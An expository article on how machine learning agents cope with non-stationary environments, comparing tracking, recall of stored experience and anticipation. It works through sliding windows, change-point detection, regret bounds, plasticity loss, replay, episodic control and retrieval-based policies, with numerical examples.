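# Anticipating environmental change: model-based prediction versus adaptation from past experience

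## How environments change and how a learner can respond

Machine learning systems learn from data gathered under one set of conditions and often have to work under another. A robot that learned to walk on dry floors may have to cross a wet one, and a sales forecast built on last year's customers may be applied to this year's. A difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives later is called a distribution shift, and a system can respond to one in broadly three ways. Tracking means updating from recent data once the change has begun to show. Recall means using what the system stored when conditions were last similar. Anticipation means predicting the change from a model of what drives it and choosing behaviour for conditions the system has not yet observed.

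All three approaches learn from the past, but an anticipating system learns a rule for how conditions change, while a recalling system keeps a record of past conditions. Which approach works best depends heavily on what changes and how regularly.

### Agents, environments and stationarity

Reinforcement learning studies agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number that scores each step. The environment is everything outside the agent that determines what it observes and what reward its actions bring. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed.

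The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five components:

- a set of states, such as the positions of a car or the health conditions of a patient
- a set of actions, such as directions to drive in or drugs to prescribe
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s
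- a reward function r(s, a)
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The value of a policy from state s is the reward the agent can expect from following it, V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest value. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

An MDP is stationary if its transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time. Old data are then as informative about the environment as new data, and if the MDP has no time limit, the agent loses nothing by using a policy that doesn't depend on the time. Most reinforcement learning methods assume stationarity. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) warn in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* that these methods may lag behind the environment when the assumption fails.

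Whether an environment counts as stationary depends partly on what the agent can observe. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* that an MDP whose transitions or rewards vary with time becomes stationary if time is added to the state, so that s becomes the pair (s, t). The rules then no longer change, but an agent that observes only s is missing part of the state. For example, traffic that depends on the time of day looks erratic to a driver who doesn't know the time.

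The problem remains hard after this change of variables because each value of t occurs only once. Experience at one moment helps at another only if some regularity connects them, and Khetarpal and colleagues note that an arbitrarily changing environment gives no consistent signal to learn from. Theorists therefore restrict how the environment can change. One common restriction limits the speed of change: for some constant C, a component f of the environment must satisfy |f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| < C|t − t′| for every input i. Another allows f to jump but keeps it constant between jumps. Each constant stretch is called a regime, and *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this piecewise form to describe an agent that faces tasks one after another.

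### What changes

The simplest cases come from supervised learning, where a system predicts a target y from inputs x. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) distinguish two of them in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. If a car detector has seen only sunny days and then meets snow, the distribution of inputs P(x) has shifted, though what counts as a car is the same. If a patient develops resistance to a drug, the same dose has a smaller effect, so the relation P(y | x) has changed. The sunny photographs are still correct examples of cars, though too narrow a sample, while records of the drug's earlier effect would now lead to the wrong dose.

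Because an agent acts, it faces additional kinds of change. The dynamics can change, as when a floor becomes slippery and the same motor command moves a robot farther. The rewards can also change while the dynamics stay the same. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, describe how each change affects stored experience. After a switch in rewards, a sequence of actions that once scored highly becomes a bad example to imitate. After a change in dynamics, the old record of each action's effects misleads planning. Sensors can also start to report differently, and a command can acquire a new effect. A signal sometimes marks the change, but otherwise the agent has to infer it from outcomes that may arrive late.

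Much environmental change leaves the ranking of an agent's actions the same, and the agent can ignore it. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, simulate a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among actions with uncertain payoffs. Their two options share large, fast fluctuations in payoff, and each payoff also drifts slowly on its own. In their sample run of 1,000 periods, the payoffs moved constantly, but the better option changed only five times. The learning algorithms they tested did worse when the separate drift was faster, while the speed of the shared fluctuations hardly affected performance.

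### How change unfolds, and who causes it

Researchers who work on data streams usually classify change by how it unfolds over time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) uses the example of someone reading the news. When she is given an assignment on meat prices in New Zealand, the articles she wants change suddenly. When she slowly becomes interested in buying a flat, the change is gradual, and she keeps reading about her old topics while the share of property news rises. Early in a gradual change, the few new examples are easy to mistake for noise. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on consumers as an example of sudden change. It also distinguishes gradual change from incremental change, which passes through intermediate conditions with no clear boundary between old and new.

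Change can also be recurring, meaning that an earlier regime returns after some interval. If it returns on a schedule, as day and night do, the change is periodic. Keeping old experience helps a learner in both cases, and knowing the time also helps when the change is periodic.

When change is random, a learner cannot predict when the next change will come, but knowing how often changes occur is still useful. In the experiment reported in *Rats optimally accumulate and discount evidence in a dynamic environment* (2017), a hidden state flipped between two values with a fixed chance per unit of time, and rats had to infer its current value from clicks on their left and right. The best strategy is to add up the clicks but discount older ones, and to discount them more steeply the more often the state flips.

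The word "non-stationary" causes confusion here. In probability theory, a randomly flipping state is a stationary process because its statistics are the same at every time. Min and Russo remark that in the bandit literature it still counts as non-stationary because the state varies. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) proposes a test that uses only what the agent experiences. Under this test, a bandit is stationary if the joint distribution of a sequence of rewards depends on the actions taken and not on the time steps at which the agent takes them. The flipping state fails the test because rewards from neighbouring steps resemble each other more than rewards from distant ones.

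The agent can itself cause the environment to change. Khetarpal and colleagues call change passive if it does not depend on the agent's actions, active if it does, and hybrid if it is a mixture. Other agents that are still learning also cause change, since each one's new behaviour alters the transitions and rewards that the others face. Prediction systems can change their environment too. *Performative Prediction* (2020) observes that traffic forecasts influence traffic, and that the usual response is to keep retraining the model on the resulting data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the effect as a map D(θ), the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. Parameters that were best for the original data are then unlikely to be best for D(θ). In one of the paper's examples, a family buys books after learning that a model of pupils'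 success counts the books at home.

In large systems, some of the change comes from the system itself. Madani (2024), in *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners*, studies a system that keeps forming new concepts, which changes the input to its existing predictors even when the outside world stays the same.

### Models and forgetting

An agent can learn in an MDP with or without a model. A model-based agent uses its data to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards, then plans by computing a good policy as though the estimates were correct. A model-free agent directly learns how good each action is in each state, or learns the policy itself. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods reach the best possible data efficiency with a simulator, in live interaction and from a fixed data set, while standard versions of Q-learning, a classic model-free method, fall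 short in some cases. It is not yet known whether a model-free method can match them while still using less memory. These results apply to environments that have finitely many states and rules that stay fixed while the agent learns, so they do not show which approach handles change better.

A world model predicts what an agent will observe after an action. One clear advantage is that the agent can reuse it. If only the rewards change, and the agent knows the new ones, it can keep its estimates of the dynamics and plan again. But the model predicts under the rules it has learned, so it does not by itself anticipate a change in those rules. To do that, the agent also needs some account of how the rules will change.

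A neural network can lose earlier skills as it learns from new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same parameters serve old and new tasks, and ordinary training adjusts them to reduce the error on current data only. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a taxi-driving agent that meets the morning rush, then lunchtime, then the evening rush. If the agent trains only on current traffic, each period's updates can undo what it learned in the others, even though it will face all three again the next day. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim of continual learning as acquiring new knowledge while retaining the old.

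### Two rooms, three learners

An invented example shows how the three responses differ. A reward sits in one of two rooms and moves to the other every 10 steps. At each step the agent picks a room and then learns where the reward was.

- The tracker stays put until it has missed three times in a row, then changes room.
- The recaller has stored both regimes, along with the right choice for each, and recognises from a single miss which one has returned.
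- The anticipator knows the period, counts the steps and changes room at the moment the reward moves.

In a second version the reward has no schedule and moves with probability 0.1 at every step. The anticipator knows that probability and makes the best prediction it can. The share of the reward that each learner earns in the long run is:

| Learner | Moves every 10 steps | Moves with probability 0.1 per step |
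|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 70% | about 77% |
| Recaller | 90% | 90% |
| Anticipator | 100% | 90% |

The scores for the fixed schedule come from counting misses: three in every ten steps, one, and none. The gap between the tracker and the recaller is partly due to the set-up, because with feedback this clean a tracker could change room after one miss and do just as well as the recaller. The three misses represent the extra evidence a learner needs when its data are noisy and it has to rebuild its estimate after each change. This delay causes more misses when the reward moves more often. Tracking can also help in environments that don't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, by Sutton, Koop and Silver, contrasts tracking with converging on a fixed solution and gives a stationary problem on which tracking can beat any converging algorithm.

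We can calculate the tracker's 77% from a, the share of steps on which it picks the room where the reward last was. A tenth of those steps are misses, so 0.1a of all steps come after one miss and 0.09a come after two. The three shares add up to 1, so a = 1/1.19, or about 0.84. The tracker finds the reward with probability 0.9 when it picks that room and 0.1 otherwise, so its overall success rate is 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 ≈ 0.77. It does a little better than on the fixed schedule because the reward sometimes returns before the third miss.

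In the random version, anticipation does no better than fast recall. The best prediction is always that the reward will stay where it last was, which is wrong one time in ten, and the recaller already acts on it. An agent that kept changing rooms every 10 steps regardless of the outcomes would fall to 50%. The reward moves once every 10 steps on average in both versions, but the versions differ in predictability. Min and Russo measure this with the entropy rate of the best action, roughly the amount of new information per step needed to keep up with it. They use this rate to bound regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. The rate is zero for the fixed schedule and about 0.47 bits per step for the random one.

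In a version with more rooms in a row, the reward moves one door to the right every 10 steps. After 40 steps it has been in rooms 1 to 4, and it moves to room 5 for the first time. The recaller has no stored entry for room 5, so it has to fall back on tracking. A learner that knows how the reward moves picks room 5 at once. A learner with the wrong rule, such as one that had concluded from the two-room version that rewards alternate, would go back to room 3.

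The example also assumes that the anticipator has a perfect clock, which animals lack. Psychologists give animals a similar problem, the midsession reversal task, with 80 choices between two options. One option brings food for the first 40 trials and the other for the last 40. An animal that stays with the first option until it fails and then switches misses only one reward. *Giving time a chance in the midsession reversal task* (Soares, Pinto and Machado, 2023) reports that humans and rhesus macaques tend to do this, but pigeons often use elapsed time to judge when the reversal will happen, and make errors both before and after it. The researchers doubled the interval between trials for six trained pigeons and made every choice bring food. In the four birds with a measurable switching point, it moved from about trial 41 to about trial 19, which was close to the same elapsed time in the session.

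Salinas, Vasconcelos and Machado (2025), in *Midsession Reversal Task with Variable Trial Spacings*, repeated the test on 14 starlings with intervals of varying length between trials. The birds' switches moved in the direction that timing predicts, but not as far. In some sessions the birds seemed to be timing, and in others they seemed to be counting or responding to recent outcomes. Sometimes the same bird showed different patterns in different sessions. The authors conclude that several cues combine to control the choice.

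## Tracking a change after it has happened

A tracking learner gives recent data more weight than old data, but its estimates will still be a little out of date. Some trackers discount old data at a constant rate, whether or not anything has changed. Others keep all their data until a statistical test detects a change, and then start again.

### Windows and discounts

The simplest tracker uses a sliding window: it averages the last w observations and ignores everything older. Suppose it has to estimate a mean that drifts upwards by δ per step, from observations with noise of standard deviation σ. Its error has two parts:

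- Noise: the average of w observations has variance σ²/w, which falls as the window gets longer.
- Lag: the observations are on average about w/2 steps old, so the estimate trails the true mean by about δw/2, which rises as the window gets longer.

The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

error ≈ σ²/w + (δw/2)²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero. This means that δ²w/2 = σ²/w², which gives the best window:

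w* = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

With noise of standard deviation σ = 1 and drift of δ = 0.01 per step, the best window is about 27 observations. Its squared error is about 0.055, two thirds of it from noise. A window of 10 gives an error of 0.10, and a window of 100 gives 0.26. A learner that averages its whole history is 5 units behind after 1,000 steps, for a squared error of about 25. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and its error is four times as large.

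Discounting reduces the weight of old data more smoothly than a window does. After each observation x, the learner moves its estimate m a small fraction α of the way towards x, so that m becomes m + α(x − m). An observation k steps old then has weight α(1 − α)^k. With α = 2/w, the noise and lag are about the same as for a window of length w, so the two methods perform almost equally well on a steady drift. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) treats a window as an extreme discount that removes all weight from data beyond a certain age. A window therefore contains no data from before a sudden jump once w steps have passed, while a discounted average still gives those data some weight, which shrinks with each step.

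### Forgetting while choosing

An agent that chooses among actions has a further difficulty because it sees only the payoff of the action it takes. A standard method for bandit problems, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, scores each action by its average payoff plus a bonus that is larger for actions with fewer tries, then takes the action with the highest score. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008), by Garivier and Moulines, analyses a discounted version and a sliding-window version. The sliding-window version counts only recent tries, so the bonus of a neglected action rises until the agent tries it again.

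These repeated tries reduce reward when nothing has changed, but an agent cannot safely give them up. Garivier and Moulines prove that if a policy's regret grows only logarithmically in a stationary environment, its regret over T steps can reach at least the order of T/log T when sudden changes occur, which is close to losing a constant amount at every step. Such a policy tries inferior actions too rarely to detect when one improves.

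*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) studies how old data delay this correction. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 2 gives 0 for the first half of the run and 1 afterwards. An agent that usually takes the action with the best average reward over its whole history will keep preferring action 1 until it has received as many 1s as 0s from action 2. Occasional random exploration does not solve the problem, because more exploration before the change also adds more zeros to the average.

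A window limits this inertia, but a short one makes the agent keep relearning small differences between actions even when nothing changes, and a long one keeps outdated payoffs in the average. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for every window length, windowed UCB has regret of order T^(2/3) over T steps on some problem with at most one change, while other algorithms achieve about T^(1/2) on all such problems. Over a million steps, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

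### Detecting a change point

The alternative to constant forgetting is to test for a change. A detector can raise a false alarm before anything has changed, or it can respond late. Researchers usually measure false alarms by the average time until one occurs. *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) explains that they do so because the probability of a false alarm depends on when the change comes, and approaches one if the change comes late enough. No detector has the shortest delay for every possible change point, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains in its account of the statistician Gary Lorden. In 1971 Lorden proposed comparing the worst-case expected delay of detectors that meet the same limit on false alarms.

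By that standard the best detector is CuSum, short for cumulative sum, provided that the distributions before and after the change are known. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to E. S. Page's work on quality control in factories. It has three steps:

1. For each observation, compute the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the new distribution than under the old one.
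2. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
3. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold b.

Before the change, the total tends to fall, and the resets keep it near zero. After the change, it rises by D per observation on average, where D measures how different the two distributions are, so the delay is about b/D observations. The average time to a false alarm is at least e^b observations. If the mean of normally distributed data shifts by μ, then D = μ²/(2σ²).

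For a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 observations requires b = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, which gives a delay of about 14 observations. A limit of one per 10,000 raises the delay only to about 18. Small shifts are much harder to detect, because a shift a tenth as large provides a hundredth of the information per observation. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot an example of a small shift that can't be seen by eye. A related test, set to raise the alarm when the calculated probability of a change reached 80%, took about 500 observations to detect it.

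In a Markov decision process, the agent's behaviour affects the delay in detecting a change. The measure of difference in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) depends on the agent's policy, because the policy determines which parts of the environment the agent samples.

A learner rarely knows the new distribution in advance. The generalised likelihood ratio test, or GLR test, estimates it from the data. For every way of splitting n stored observations into k earlier and n − k later ones, it compares the two averages. With normally distributed noise, the score of a split is

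k(n − k)/n × (difference between the averages)²/2σ²

and the test raises the alarm if any split scores above a threshold. Suppose the learner has 100 observations from before a change of one standard deviation. With the threshold that Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, use for runs of 50,000 steps, it needs about 34 new observations. If the change is half a standard deviation, 100 old observations are too few: apart from lucky noise, the score never reaches the threshold, however long the learner waits. A detector thus needs enough data from both sides of a change.

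Gerogiannis and colleagues combine such a test with any bandit algorithm made for stationary problems. Their method, DAL, follows the algorithm most of the time, but regularly forces it to try a small set of actions chosen to reveal changes. When the test signals a change, DAL restarts the algorithm from scratch. In simulations with an average of about 9, 76 or 660 sudden changes, DAL had lower regret than rival methods in nine kinds of bandit problem. Its advantage was smaller when changes were frequent, because DAL missed more of the short periods between them.

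The same researchers also tested slow, random drift, which has no change point to find. They compared DAL with WeightUCB, a discounting method, and gave WeightUCB the true amount of variation. DAL did better when each step was small, because such drift is hard to tell from noise and keeping old data does little harm. When payoffs were a linear function of an action's features, WeightUCB did better than DAL once the steps exceeded about 0.1. Large steps can make old estimates useless before a test has enough evidence to justify a restart.

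Detection is less reliable when several agents learn together. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a more sensitive detector found changes sooner but raised many more alarms before any change had happened. A longer window reduced these early alarms but delayed detection. After a change in rewards, the delay also varied widely between training runs. One likely reason is that the agents' learning alters the data the detector monitors.

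### What theory guarantees

Theorists judge a tracking agent by dynamic regret, which compares it at each step with the best policy for the rules at that step. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define dynamic regret as the sum over all steps of ρ*ₜ − E[rₜ], where ρ*ₜ is the best long-run average reward under the rules at time t and rₜ is the agent's reward. They limit the environment's total change over the run with two variation budgets. B_r adds up the largest change in any mean reward from each step to the next, and B_p does the same for transition probabilities.

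For an algorithm that plans with data from a sliding window, Cheung and colleagues prove that dynamic regret is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

D × (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) × S^(2/3) × A^(1/2) × T^(3/4)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D is the largest number of steps that the agent needs, on average and by the best route, to get from one state to another. If the total change grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step goes to zero. Sixteen times as much change doubles the bound and makes the recommended window about a quarter as long.

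With only one state, the problem becomes a bandit, and the recommended window is A^(1/3) × (T/B_r)^(2/3). A mean that drifts by δ per step has B_r = δT, so the window is proportional to δ^(−2/3), as in the calculation for the drifting mean.

Windows need more care when there are several states. Cheung and colleagues describe an environment with two states in which one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the other state, and the two actions occasionally swap effects. If the agent happens to choose the action that keeps it in place almost every time, it will estimate from its window that neither action lets it change states, even though it can always do so in one step. The algorithm corrects for this by also considering transition probabilities somewhat further from the observed averages. An extended version tries different window lengths as it runs and achieves the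 same bound without knowing the budgets in advance.

The bound has to grow with the amount of change because it covers every possible pattern. Suppose N changes divide T steps into segments of equal length, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is slightly better in each segment. Earlier segments then give no information about the next one. Learning the better action in a segment of T/N steps adds regret of order √(T/N), so the total over N segments is of order √(NT). *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) proves a lower bound with this dependence on N and T for Markov decision processes. This lower bound holds for every algorithm, including one that forecasts, because the coin tosses cannot be predicted.

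A variation budget counts predictable and random changes equally. In the two-room example with a fixed schedule, the total change grows in proportion to T, so the bound gives no useful guarantee, even though the anticipator never makes a mistake.

The DARLING algorithm, which extends detection and restarting to Markov decision processes, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors without knowing the number of changes. The proof assumes that changes are far enough apart to detect and that random exploration can reach the environment's states. In tests by Gerogiannis and colleagues, DARLING earned more reward than every competing algorithm in all ten environments, most of which did not meet these assumptions. They also found an error in the proof behind MASTER, previously the leading method of this type. They calculate that MASTER's detector could not respond in their settings until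 more than 10^19 episodes had passed.

### Repairing part of a model

Restarting discards everything the agent has learned, including what is still true. A planner can avoid this if its model consists of separate rules. Karia, Verma and colleagues (2024) built such a planner, CLaP, in *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings*. For each action, the model lists the required conditions, the possible effects and their probabilities. A warehouse robot's rule for picking up a box, for example, might require an empty gripper and include a 10% chance that the box slips.

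CLaP checks the outcome of each action against the model. If the model rules out that outcome, CLaP marks the condition or effect that was wrong. It then builds alternative versions of the rule that differ only on that point, plans a sequence of actions for which these versions predict different results, and keeps the version that matches what happens.

When every outcome is possible but the frequencies have changed, CLaP detects the change with a chi-square test, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the possible effects. It runs the test only after more than 100 recorded outcomes. If a gripper that should slip 20 times in 200 attempts slips 40 times, the total is about 22, far above the usual 5% cut-off of 3.8. CLaP then re-estimates the probabilities for that action alone.

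Karia and colleagues tested CLaP in four standard planning domains, with five tasks in each and 100,000 simulated steps per task. Between tasks, they changed the conditions or effects of one randomly chosen action without informing the planner. CLaP needed less experience to adapt than either Q-learning or a planner that relearned its whole model after each discrepancy. In a domain with elevators, the planner that relearned everything used all its steps on actions the task didn't require, and did worse than Q-learning. Because these tests changed one action at a time, they favoured methods that repair only the affected part of a model.

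A smaller test isolated the check on frequencies. One lever reached the goal with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2. In the next task, these probabilities changed to 0.1 and 0.9. CLaP switched levers and reached about 1,550 goals in total. The planner without the check stayed with the first lever and reached about 950.

CLaP can still miss an improvement, such as a new shortcut, while its old route works, because it explores only when its model contains no route to the goal or its plans keep failing. DAL's forced tries address the same weakness in bandits. Local repair is also harder in a neural world model, where the same parameters encode many rules.

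### When networks stop learning

Tracking a change requires a learner that can still learn, but neural networks can gradually lose this ability during long training. This problem is called loss of plasticity. It makes new skills harder to learn, whereas catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old ones.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, show how severely a network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and gave the images new random labels in each task. After 50 tasks, its accuracy on the training data had fallen from 100% to chance. When they instead blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Liu and Mou argue that a small change moves the best parameters only slightly, so training can follow them, while an abrupt change can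 leave the network stuck in a poor solution. Slow drift thus both reduces a neural network's lag in tracking a change and preserves its ability to learn.

Larger networks keep their plasticity for longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) per turn. At intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. At first, training on other languages tended to help the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but every model eventually got slower. The turning point came after about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83 turns, where P is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size multiplies the number of turns by about 1.8.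 By this formula, a model with a billion parameters would reach its turning point after about 1.8 trillion tokens.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages throughout training, so changing data are not the only cause. The researchers found growing parameters, units with little activity, and attention heads that had become too diffuse or too narrow, but none of these consistently matched the loss of plasticity.

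*FIRE* (2026) describes several kinds of remedies, which reset some of the weights, keep the weights near their starting values, or preserve the variety of the network's internal features. How well they work depends on the network. In Liu and Mou's tests, a penalty on large weights worked well for a deep image network but failed for the small digit network. Restarting from fresh weights, as detection methods do, restores plasticity but erases everything the network has learned.

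### Where tracking is enough

Tracking works well when drift is slow compared with the noise. If the mean in the earlier calculation drifts by 0.0001 per step, the best window is about 585 observations and the typical error is 0.05, a twentieth of the noise in one observation. Tracking is also hard to improve on when change has no pattern. If a mean is as likely to rise as to fall at each step, the best forecast of its next value is the current estimate. When the drift is steady, the estimate lags by a predictable amount, and a learner can reduce this lag by fitting a line to recent data and extending it.

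The harm that errors cause matters as much as their size, since a tracker detects a change only from its consequences. A delay of 14 observations does much more harm when each one is a patient who receives a dose that no longer works than when each one is a news headline that a reader ignores. A tracker that keeps no record of earlier regimes is also delayed again each time an old regime returns.

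## Recalling stored experience

An agent that stores its past experience does not have to relearn conditions that recur, provided it retrieves the relevant experience in time. In *Retrieval-Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Friesen and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone planning a holiday meal who remembers that the shop sold out of fresh produce last time, and so goes early. The shopper can do this without knowing why the produce sold out.

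Agents use stored experience in four main ways:

| Use | What the store holds | How the agent looks it up | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past steps, with actions and rewards | Random draw | Trains on it again |
| Episodic control | Situations, and the reward that followed each action | Nearest neighbours | Averages it to estimate an action's value |
| Retrieval-augmented policy | Past trajectories or demonstrations | Nearest neighbours or a learned search | Feeds it to the policy as extra input |
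| Policy library | Whole policies or skills | Recognition of the regime or task | Runs the stored policy |

### Replay against forgetting

A replay buffer stores an agent's past steps so that the agent can keep training on them. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) uses one to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Its method, CLEAR, trains a network on equal amounts of new experience and random samples from the buffer.

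An earlier version of the policy chose the actions in the buffer, so CLEAR has to correct for the difference. It multiplies the update from each old step by π(a)/μ(a), up to a cap, where μ(a) is the probability that the old policy gave to the action and π(a) is the probability that the present policy gives it. An action that the agent would now take half as often therefore counts half as much. CLEAR also adds a penalty on replayed steps,

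Σ μ(a) log(μ(a)/π(a))

summed over all actions, which grows as the present policy moves away from the old one. A similar penalty applies to the network's value estimates.

Rolnick and colleagues trained a network on three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated 3D environments, and switched between the tasks in a repeating cycle. With ordinary training, performance on each task fell as soon as the next one began. CLEAR, which received no signal when the task changed, scored an average of 31.4 on an exploration task over the whole run, compared with 18.0 for ordinary training and 32.4 for a network that trained on all three tasks at once. On a puzzle with keys and doors, CLEAR averaged 18.1, compared with 10.9 for ordinary training and 20.6 for the network that trained on all three tasks at once.

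In a run of 900 million frames, a buffer of 5 million frames did almost as well as one of 450 million. Leaving out new data hurt performance more. When the network trained on replay alone, the later a new task arrived, the worse the network did on it, because the task made up a smaller share of the buffer.

CLEAR's weights correct for changes in the policy but not in the environment. If a reward has changed, the buffer still contains the old one, and replay keeps training the network towards it. A world model trained on such a buffer has the same problem. The three DeepMind Lab tasks did not expose this weakness because they hardly conflict, since a network that learned all three together did as well as three separate networks. Rolnick and colleagues contrast them with tasks that do conflict, such as learning to drive on the left and on the right. They also warn that preserving old behaviour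 could do harm if the set of available actions changes.

Developers still use replay, which mixes old data with new. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* lists it among the ways to update a language model without erasing what it has learned.

### Episodic control

Replay changes behaviour slowly, because each training step adjusts a network's parameters only slightly. Episodic control lets an agent use an experience as soon as it has stored it. The agent looks up what followed each action in similar situations and picks the action that led to the best results. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) describes such an agent, built to play Atari video games.

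A neural network converts the screen into a vector h, called a key. For each action, the agent keeps a separate memory of past keys hᵢ and their values Qᵢ. Each value is the discounted reward from the next 100 steps plus an estimate of the reward after that. To evaluate an action, the agent finds the 50 nearest keys in that action's memory and averages their values, giving more weight to closer keys:

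Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ

wᵢ = k(h, hᵢ) / Σⱼ k(h, hⱼ)

k(h, hᵢ) = 1 / (‖h − hᵢ‖² + 0.001)

Suppose an agent has three memories of going left, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 from the present situation, with values of 10, 4 and 0. The function k gives 90.9, 24.4 and 4.0, so the weights are 0.76, 0.20 and 0.03, and the estimate is 8.4. The agent goes left but receives nothing this time, so it stores a fourth memory with a value of 0. If it later returns to exactly the same situation, the new memory is at distance 0 and k is 1,000. This single experience lowers the estimate from 8.4 to 0.9.

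Pritzel and colleagues compared their agent with standard deep reinforcement learning methods on 57 games, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. After a million frames, or less than five hours of play, the agent's median score was 16.7%, while the standard methods were still close to zero. After 10 million frames, its median was 54.6%, compared with 22.4% for the best standard method. By 40 million frames, a network with a refined form of replay had overtaken it, scoring 89.0% to the agent's 83.3%.

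*Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) explains that episodic control suits nearly deterministic environments. If luck has a large effect on outcomes, one good result is weak evidence that the same action will work again. The paper also notes that lookup tables generalise poorly and argues for combining them with an ordinary deep network.

### Retrieved experience as an input

In episodic control, the agent averages its neighbours' values, following a rule set by the designer. Later systems train a network to interpret the neighbours instead. Goyal and colleagues gave an agent a second network that searches a sample of its replay buffer for moments with a similar lead-up and returns a summary of what happened next.

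Retrieval raised the agent's mean score by 11% across two billion steps of Atari games, far beyond the point at which Neural Episodic Control had lost its lead. Goyal and colleagues also made the design similar to Neural Episodic Control by removing the search network's separate internal state, and the benefit disappeared.

Retrieval can also combine experience from different tasks. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, an agent without retrieval succeeded 45% of the time. Access to data from the current task raised this to 64%, and access to data from all 40 tasks to 74%. On tasks made up of several simpler ones, the agent drew on data from other tasks 54% of the time, compared with 21% on the rest.

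A store can also give a trained agent new information without retraining. Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, using Go on a small 9×9 board. Their agent searched about 50 million positions from expert games for ones similar to its current position. With each match, it received the next ten moves, the final board and the result. The agent then played against Pachi, a Go program whose games led to positions unlike those in the store. When the researchers added about 600,000 positions from games against Pachi, the agent found closer matches and won more often, although its parameters had not changed.

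Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, began with an agent that needs no training at all. Called Retrieve and Play, it searches a few expert demonstrations for the state nearest to the present one and copies the expert's action. In unfamiliar games and robot tasks, it matched or outperformed much larger agents that had trained on many other tasks. REGENT combines the copied action with the output of a network trained on 145 other tasks:

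action = e^(−10d) × copied action + (1 − e^(−10d)) × network's action

Here d is the distance to the nearest stored state, on a scale from 0 to 1. The copied action has 90% of the weight at d = 0.01, 37% at 0.1 and 5% at 0.3. In games, the formula mixes the probabilities of the possible actions. Without this mixing, REGENT did no better than random play in unfamiliar environments. It had trouble with new robot bodies and with very long games.

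Robotics researchers have since applied the idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *RICL* (2025) trains such a model to use retrieved demonstrations. According to *When Does Retrieval Help?* (2026), the robot looks up a few relevant moments at every time step while its parameters stay fixed. In *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, Park, Park and Kim (2026) made the demonstrations easier to collect by using sources such as videos of human hands. They trained a policy on matched pairs of these and robot demonstrations, then froze it. An operator can add a task just by adding new videos to the store.

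### Libraries of policies

A store can also hold complete policies. A taxi-driving agent, for example, could keep one policy for rush hour and another for lunchtime. It calculates how likely its latest observations would be under each stored regime and switches to the policy for the most likely regime.

A library can also help the agent detect changes sooner, because it can supply the new distribution, which CuSum needs in advance and the GLR test has to estimate. After detection, the agent can use the stored policy immediately.

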